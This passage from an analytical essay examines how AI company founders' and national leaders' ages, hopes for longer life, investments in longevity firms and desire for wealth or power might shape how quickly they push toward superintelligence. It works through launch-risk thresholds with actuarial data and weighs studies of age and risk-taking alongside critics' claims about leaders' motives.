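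The structure also depends on who holds power inside the company. Mowshowitz reports that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and employees who own shares have a financial interest in the share price. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days. The Trust would then matter more, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety.

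None of this obliges Anthropic to go slowly. Mowshowitz says the company told investors that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it would lose to rivals if it failed. Directors are as free to hurry, whether for money or for other reasons, as they are to wait. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty to balance other people's interests, so the public cannot. Diversified investors who want the whole industry to slow down have no more power over the board than those who want next quarter's sales to rise.

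## Leaders' ages, hopes for longer life and other personal stakes

If a successful superintelligence could cure ageing, everyone who runs an AI company or a government has a personal reason to want it before they die. This includes Anthropic's founders, even though they can overrule impatient shareholders. How strong the reason is depends heavily on the leader's age.

### What self-interest would recommend

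A leader might care only about living as long as possible, not discount, and expect life after launch to be longer but no better. If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, then under Bostrom's formula this leader should launch at once at any risk up to 15 percent with 50 years left to live, 27 percent with 25 and 48 percent with 10. The threshold rises mainly because a leader with fewer years left is more likely to die during the wait. In the formula, the chance of dying is 2 percent a year for a leader with 50 years left and 10 percent for one with 10. The ordinary years lost in a failed launch matter little compared with the 1,400 years a successful one would offer.

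Assuming a constant risk of death distorts these thresholds, as it did the averages for the whole population. According to the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, an American man of 41, the age of OpenAI's Sam Altman, has 37.7 years left on average but only a 0.33 percent chance of dying in the coming year. The formula assumes a risk about eight times as high. The next table compares the formula's thresholds with ones based on the real risk for the coming year. In the last column, the risk of death rises with age while safety work continues.

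| Age (American men) | Average years left | Threshold, constant risk of death | Threshold, real risk of death | Best wait if launch risk is 20% today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 37.7 | 20% | 2% | 13 years |
| 55 | 25.7 | 26% | 6% | 7 years |
| 70 | 14.7 | 39% | 17% | 1 year |
| 80 | 8.5 | 52% | 35% | none |

A purely selfish man of 41 should therefore wait about 13 years, until the risk has fallen to about 5 percent. He has an 89 percent chance of living another 20 years anyway, so he loses little by waiting. If his risk of death were constant, the same formula would give a wait of less than three months.

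His threshold would rise to 19 percent if safety work removed only 1 percent of the risk each year. It would rise to 22 percent if he instead discounted at 3 percent a year and expected life to become ten times as good. Fear of dying first is not a good enough reason for a middle-aged leader to launch at a 20 percent risk, so one who would do so is probably impatient for a better life or doubts that safety work achieves much.

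Most of the people who run AI companies are in this position. In December 2026, Greg Brockman of OpenAI is 39, Dario Amodei 43, Demis Hassabis 50 and Elon Musk 55. The presidents of the United States, Russia and China are much older. Donald Trump is 80, Vladimir Putin 74 and Xi Jinping 73. If mortality makes leaders reckless about AI, it should affect presidents more than founders.

Family ties can change these thresholds a lot. Someone who values several lives equally should use the average of their risks of death. An 80-year-old man who cares as much about a 10-year-old grandchild as about himself has a threshold of 21 percent instead of 35, and with three such grandchildren it is 11 percent. A 41-year-old man who cares equally about himself and his 70-year-old mother has a threshold of 7 percent instead of 2. Bostrom expects such ties to roughly cancel out across the population, but they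 may not for a particular leader, and few 80-year-olds have living parents, whose higher risk of death would favor speed.

### What leaders have said about longer life

AI leaders mostly talk about longer life and better health as benefits for everyone. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) suggested that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, and might double the human lifespan to about 150. At the White House in January 2025, Altman predicted that AI would help cure diseases at an unprecedented rate. That April, Hassabis told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that AI might help cure all disease, perhaps within a decade or so.

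The forecasts were at least as ambitious by late 2026. In one video, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. In another, he said it might take 15 years and that Anthropic would try to do it "as fast as we can". According to TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026), Brockman told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that people would see significant progress against disease within 12 to 18 months, and that "death becoming a choice" was possible.

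Amodei also has a personal reason to care how fast medicine advances, though it isn't his own survival. In 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that his father had died in 2006 of an illness that became largely curable a few years later. He was angry at people who called him a doomer who wanted to slow things down, because he knew what happens when a cure comes too late. Yet he delayed Anthropic's next model within weeks of promising cures as fast as possible, so his hope for cures evidently doesn't settle every decision about pace.

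Barnett, who opposes a pause because it would delay medical progress, helped found Mechanize, a company that wants to automate most work. He says that if he got cancer and somebody blocked the cure until he died, that person would have harmed him. He uses the example to illustrate a principle about everyone's interests, which he also applies to his readers' parents.

Statements about the speaker's own survival are rarer. The clearest from an AI company's leader is one Altman made in 2018, the year before he became OpenAI's chief executive. He had paid a refundable $10,000 to join the waiting list of Nectome, a startup that hoped to preserve customers' brains for later uploading to a computer. He told *MIT Technology Review* that he assumed his brain would be uploaded. Nectome had gone through Y Combinator, the startup programme Altman then ran, so he may partly have been supporting one of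 its companies.

Peter Thiel, an early backer of both DeepMind and OpenAI, has opposed death in principle since at least 2009, when he wrote against the idea that it is inevitable for everyone. He has arranged for a company to freeze his body, but said in 2023 that he did so more as an ideological statement and didn't necessarily expect it to work. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) recounts a June 2025 interview in which Thiel hesitated before agreeing that the human race should survive. He then said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. He would rather keep his own body than become a computer program.

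Musk's views are hard to explain by fear of death alone. In 2022 he said that people shouldn't try to live for a very long time, because most people never change their minds and society would stagnate. He added that he wasn't afraid of dying and thought it would come as a relief. In 2026, however, he called longevity an extremely solvable problem.

On September 3, 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Putin and Xi, both then 72, talking about old age. AFP's *Open mic caught Xi, Putin discussing immortality* (2025) reports that Xi remarked on being 70 and said people might soon live to 150. Putin thought repeated organ transplants could bring immortality. Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025) points out that this probably wouldn't work, because ageing affects the whole body. *In a hot mic moment, Xi and Putin muse about organ transplants*,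 by Troianovski and Buckley, calls the conversation small talk. They discussed transplants and biotechnology, and nothing the two leaders said connects their hopes to the speed of AI development.

### Investments in longevity companies

Altman has also put money into longer life. MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2023) revealed that he had provided the whole $180 million behind Retro Biosciences, which aims to add ten years to the average human lifespan. He later backed a much larger funding round, according to NDTV. OpenAI has also worked with Retro, and in 2025 the two companies described a specialised AI model that had redesigned proteins used to turn adult cells back into something like stem cells.

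Others have also put money into longevity companies. Marcus, who reports on these startups, lists NewLimit, which Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase co-founded. It has raised over $200 million from investors that include Thiel's Founders Fund. Altos Labs has $3 billion, reportedly including money from Jeff Bezos. Governments fund longevity research too. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Stopping the clock* (2025), an article on Putin's growing interest in longer life, reports a research grant of up to €308,000 to Maria Vorontsova, who is widely reported to be his daughter.

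These investments show that their backers take longer life seriously or expect to make money from it, but not that anyone is hurrying AI for either reason. Altman put $375 million into the fusion company Helion, about twice his original stake in Retro, and that doesn't show that he is racing toward superintelligence to get cheap electricity.

An investor who believes in a longevity company should be more willing to delay superintelligence. Bostrom points out that a treatment for ageing changes the best launch date as soon as people expect it. In his example, if people were confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years without superintelligence, launching in 50 years might be best, because the wait would carry no more risk of death than about ten years does now. If Altman expects Retro to succeed, or Brockman expects today's AI to transform medicine by 2028,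 each has less to gain personally from an early launch.

Fried and Mills (2026), in *Longevity meets AI*, report that Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur known for his efforts to extend his life, belongs to group chats with several heads of AI companies. He hopes that if he lives another 30 years, he will see AI cure his autoimmune disease and slow or reverse his ageing. For now, he says, he would not trust an AI with his health.

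### How soon AI could lengthen lives

A drug needs to pass human trials before it can lengthen anyone's life. A study led by the trade group BIO, covering trials between 2011 and 2020, found that drugs took an average of 10.5 years to go from the first human trial to approval, and that only about one in 13 drugs entering trials won approval. At that average pace, a drug that enters trials in December 2026 would reach patients in mid-2037, slightly later than Amodei's shorter forecast for the end of cancer and heart disease.

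Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, shows which part of the process AI has shortened so far:

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Project begins | 2019 |
| Company chooses the molecule | early 2021 |
| First human trials | late 2021 to 2022 |
| Results from 71 patients | June 2025 |
| First patient in the Phase 3 trial | September 9, 2026 |
| Approval, if all goes well | late 2029 to 2030 |

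Insilico took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a candidate drug, rentosertib. This step usually takes several years. The human trials will take about eight years, not much less than average. The results so far are promising, with patients on the highest dose gaining 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks while those on a placebo lost 20. But rentosertib treats only one disease, and designing drugs much faster would not shorten most of the timetable.

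Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients and a lot of time to see any effect. The usual formula for the size of a trial supports him. Researchers need to observe only about 65 deaths to detect a halving of the death rate, which takes just under two years in a trial of 2,000 American men aged 70, half of them on a placebo. They need about 2,800 deaths to detect a 10 percent cut, which takes almost six years even with 20,000 men.

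If AI produced a dramatic treatment for ageing, a trial in old people could quickly prove that it worked, but couldn't quickly rule out harms that take a decade to appear. Those harms matter far more to someone of 41 than to someone of 80. No treatment so far comes close to halving the death rate from old age. In 2013 Google founded Calico to study ageing, and by 2025 the company had brought no drug to market.

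Barnett doubts that better medical AI alone would reverse ageing or cure cancer. He argues that medicine depends on the rest of the economy. More research money in 1925, for example, could not have produced MRI scanners, because the industry that supplies their liquid helium did not yet exist. If he is right, someone who hopes to live for centuries needs general AI rather than a narrow system for designing drugs. But people would also have to build the factories and supply chains before the treatments could reach anyone.

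The lag between launch and treatment hardly changes the selfish launch threshold. Suppose treatments arrive eight years after launch, and a person with ten years left faces a constant risk of death until then. The threshold stays at about 48 percent, because each extra year before launch also postpones the treatment by a year. The lag does lower the person's chance of benefiting, since only 45 percent of such people would survive the eight years. An old leader who understood this might still want to hurry, even though they would probably die before the treatments arrived.

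### Whether mortality and age change behaviour

The best evidence that a shorter life expectancy changes people's plans comes from Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness. Each child of an affected parent has an even chance of carrying the mutation, so who inherits it is close to random. Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey (2013) found that people who learned early that they carried it completed less education and job training and were less likely to get screened for cancer. This fits the prediction of economic theory that people invest less in their future when they expect a shorter life. But none of these decisions involved risking other people's lives.

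War is closer to the AI case, because an old leader can expose younger people to danger. Michael Horowitz, Rose McDermott and Allan Stam (2005) examined more than 100,000 interactions between states from 1875 to 2002. Older leaders were generally more likely to start military disputes and to escalate them, though the pattern differed between types of government. Bostrom's formula predicts this, but there are other explanations. Older leaders may have more experience or firmer control of their armies, and countries that expect trouble may choose older leaders.

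Companies show the opposite pattern. Soojin Yim (2013) found that an American firm whose chief executive was 20 years older was about 30 percent less likely to announce an acquisition. Acquisitions usually bring chief executives a large and permanent pay rise, and a younger one has more years to collect it. Matthew Serfling (2014) found that older chief executives spent less on research and ran less risky firms overall. A long horizon can therefore encourage risk-taking if the reward lasts and goes to the person who took the risk. A 40-year-old founder of an AI company has decades to enjoy power or fame, which may matter more than the small chance of dying next year.

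Reminders of death affect executives in different ways. Gennaro Bernile, Vineet Bhagwat and Raghavendra Rau (2017) found that chief executives who had lived through deadly natural disasters as children took more risks than others if they came from moderately affected places, but fewer if they came from the worst-hit places. Guoli Chen, Craig Crossland and Sterling Huang (2020) found that chief executives put more effort into social responsibility after a member of their board died, perhaps because they had begun to think about how people would remember them.

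Among ordinary people, older people are more cautious than younger people. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues (2017) followed people in Germany and the Netherlands for years and found that their willingness to take risks fell steadily until about age 65. Older people are also warier of AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of 11,201 American adults in the summer of 2023, 61 percent of those aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 42 percent of those under 30. The question didn't mention superintelligence or longer life, so we can't infer from the answers what older people would risk for either.

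Many people may not want a much longer life. When Pew asked 2,012 Americans in 2013 whether they would accept treatments that let them live to 120 or beyond, 56 percent said no. If most old people don't want several more decades, the formula greatly overstates how much they would risk for centuries.

No study has tested whether older AI leaders move faster, and there are too few of them for a statistical test. Individual cases don't support the idea either. Geoffrey Hinton, who is 78, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, although his age should give him more reason to hurry than anyone running a laboratory. Evidence on the other side includes a claim by Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, in October 2026 that many AI researchers had taken up smoking because they were sure AI would cure cancer. TechSpot repeats the claim, but nobody has counted how many researchers did so.

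### Power, wealth and a place in history

In the technical discussion so far, leaders want the same things from AI as everyone else and differ only in how soon they want them. Bostrom notes that some people might also have personal reasons to speed up AI development, such as "glory, profit, influence". People who take part in a successful launch could receive far more of these than others.

These rewards affect timing differently from the hope of a longer life. As in Tan's model, a cure that everyone shares gives a leader no reason to be first. Fame and control go mainly to the winner, so they add to the prize in Gan's model. A leader who wanted only to live longer should be willing to help a safer competitor. OpenAI promised something like this in its 2018 charter, which says it would stop competing with and start assisting a careful project that came close to building such AI before OpenAI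 did. It has never done so, though it could answer that no competitor has met the conditions.

The best documents on these leaders' interest in power date from OpenAI's early years and became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that nobody could stop the development of AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In September 2017, Brockman and his fellow co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that although he denied wanting absolute control, he had shown that it was extremely important to him. They also asked Altman why the CEO title mattered so much to him.

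Colleagues made these accusations in the middle of a negotiation. The same email shows how hard it is to separate ambition from rivalry, because people who want control out of distrust for a rival will behave much like people who want it for itself. Musk feared that Hassabis might create a dictatorship with AI, and Brockman and Sutskever shared that fear.

Money matters to some of them. In a 2017 journal entry revealed by the same lawsuit, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. Fortune reported that Mechanize described the size of its market on its website by citing the total earnings of the world's workers, around $60 trillion a year. But Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI, and Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders had all pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth.

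Jones's rule that richer people should accept less risk for extra consumption applies strongly to very rich leaders. With logarithmic utility and Jones's value of life, a person who spends $40 million a year should accept up to a 15 percent chance of death to spend ten times as much. With γ = 2, which makes extra consumption lose value faster, they should accept only about 1 in 8,000. A very rich person who takes large risks for money probably wants status or control, so a pledge to give the money away removes only part of the motive, especially when founders keep their voting rights.

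Curiosity and the desire for fame are harder to measure. In 2015, when Bostrom asked Hinton why he kept working on AI despite his fears about its political uses, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He had no company to sell and wasn't racing anyone to market. Amodei has criticised leaders who talk about building advanced AI "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", so he at least recognises the temptation. Häggström thinks Amodei himself wants glory, but no document shows that this desire has set Anthropic's pace.

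### Critics who put these motives first

The philosopher Émile Torres argues in *Dario Amodei’s “Age of Miracles” Is a Death Trap* (2026) that the real aim of leaders such as Amodei is for AI to replace the human condition with a "posthuman" one, and that they talk about curing cancer to win public support. Torres's main evidence is a passage in *Machines of Loving Grace* where Amodei hopes that people will gain full control over their weight, appearance, reproduction and other biological processes.

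That passage shows that Amodei welcomes more than medicine, but not that his interest in disease is insincere, and his father's death is a reason to think he means it. Letting people choose changes to their own bodies is very different from replacing humanity. Torres has a stronger case against people who say openly that AI should succeed the human species, and quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who says he meets many AI workers with that belief. But a wish to live longer can't explain the hurry of anyone who would welcome a world without people.

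Hendrycks (2026) argues in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Their motive would be excessive selflessness, unlike that of Torres's immortalists, who are too attached to themselves. They could have a discount rate of zero and be very patient, since a universe of happy minds would be worth a long wait if waiting made it more likely. Both critics may be right about some individuals, but an account that fits one leader doesn't necessarily fit the others.

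Other critics look at conduct instead of ideology. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) notes that the heads of the leading companies signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023 and then sped up. He or she concludes that people should ignore what the companies say about risk, and the same reasoning would apply to what they say about cures. But competition, money, hope and ambition would each have led the companies to speed up, so their conduct doesn't show which of these drove them. The post also appeared two months before Anthropic delayed its next model. Altman says that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

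The most common reply to all these critics is that a catastrophe would kill the leaders too. On LessWrong, a critic wrote that Altman needn't worry about losing an AI race because he had no children and was having a bunker built. Barnett answered that Altman would die with everyone else if AI caused human extinction, and that even if a bunker saved him, he would lose most of the people he knew and the economy he depends on. Altman told a *Wall Street Journal* interviewer in 2023 that he had some structures, but that none of them would help if advanced AI went wrong. He became a father in February 2025.

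Barnett's reply refutes the claim that leaders can escape the danger, but their interests may still differ from everyone else's, because people who face the same danger can gain very different amounts from launching advanced AI. With actual American death rates and safety progress of 10 percent a year, a selfish man of 80 should launch at a 35 percent risk of killing everyone. A 10-year-old's yearly risk of death is already lower than the 0.07 percent that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so the child would have no reason yet to accept any risk.
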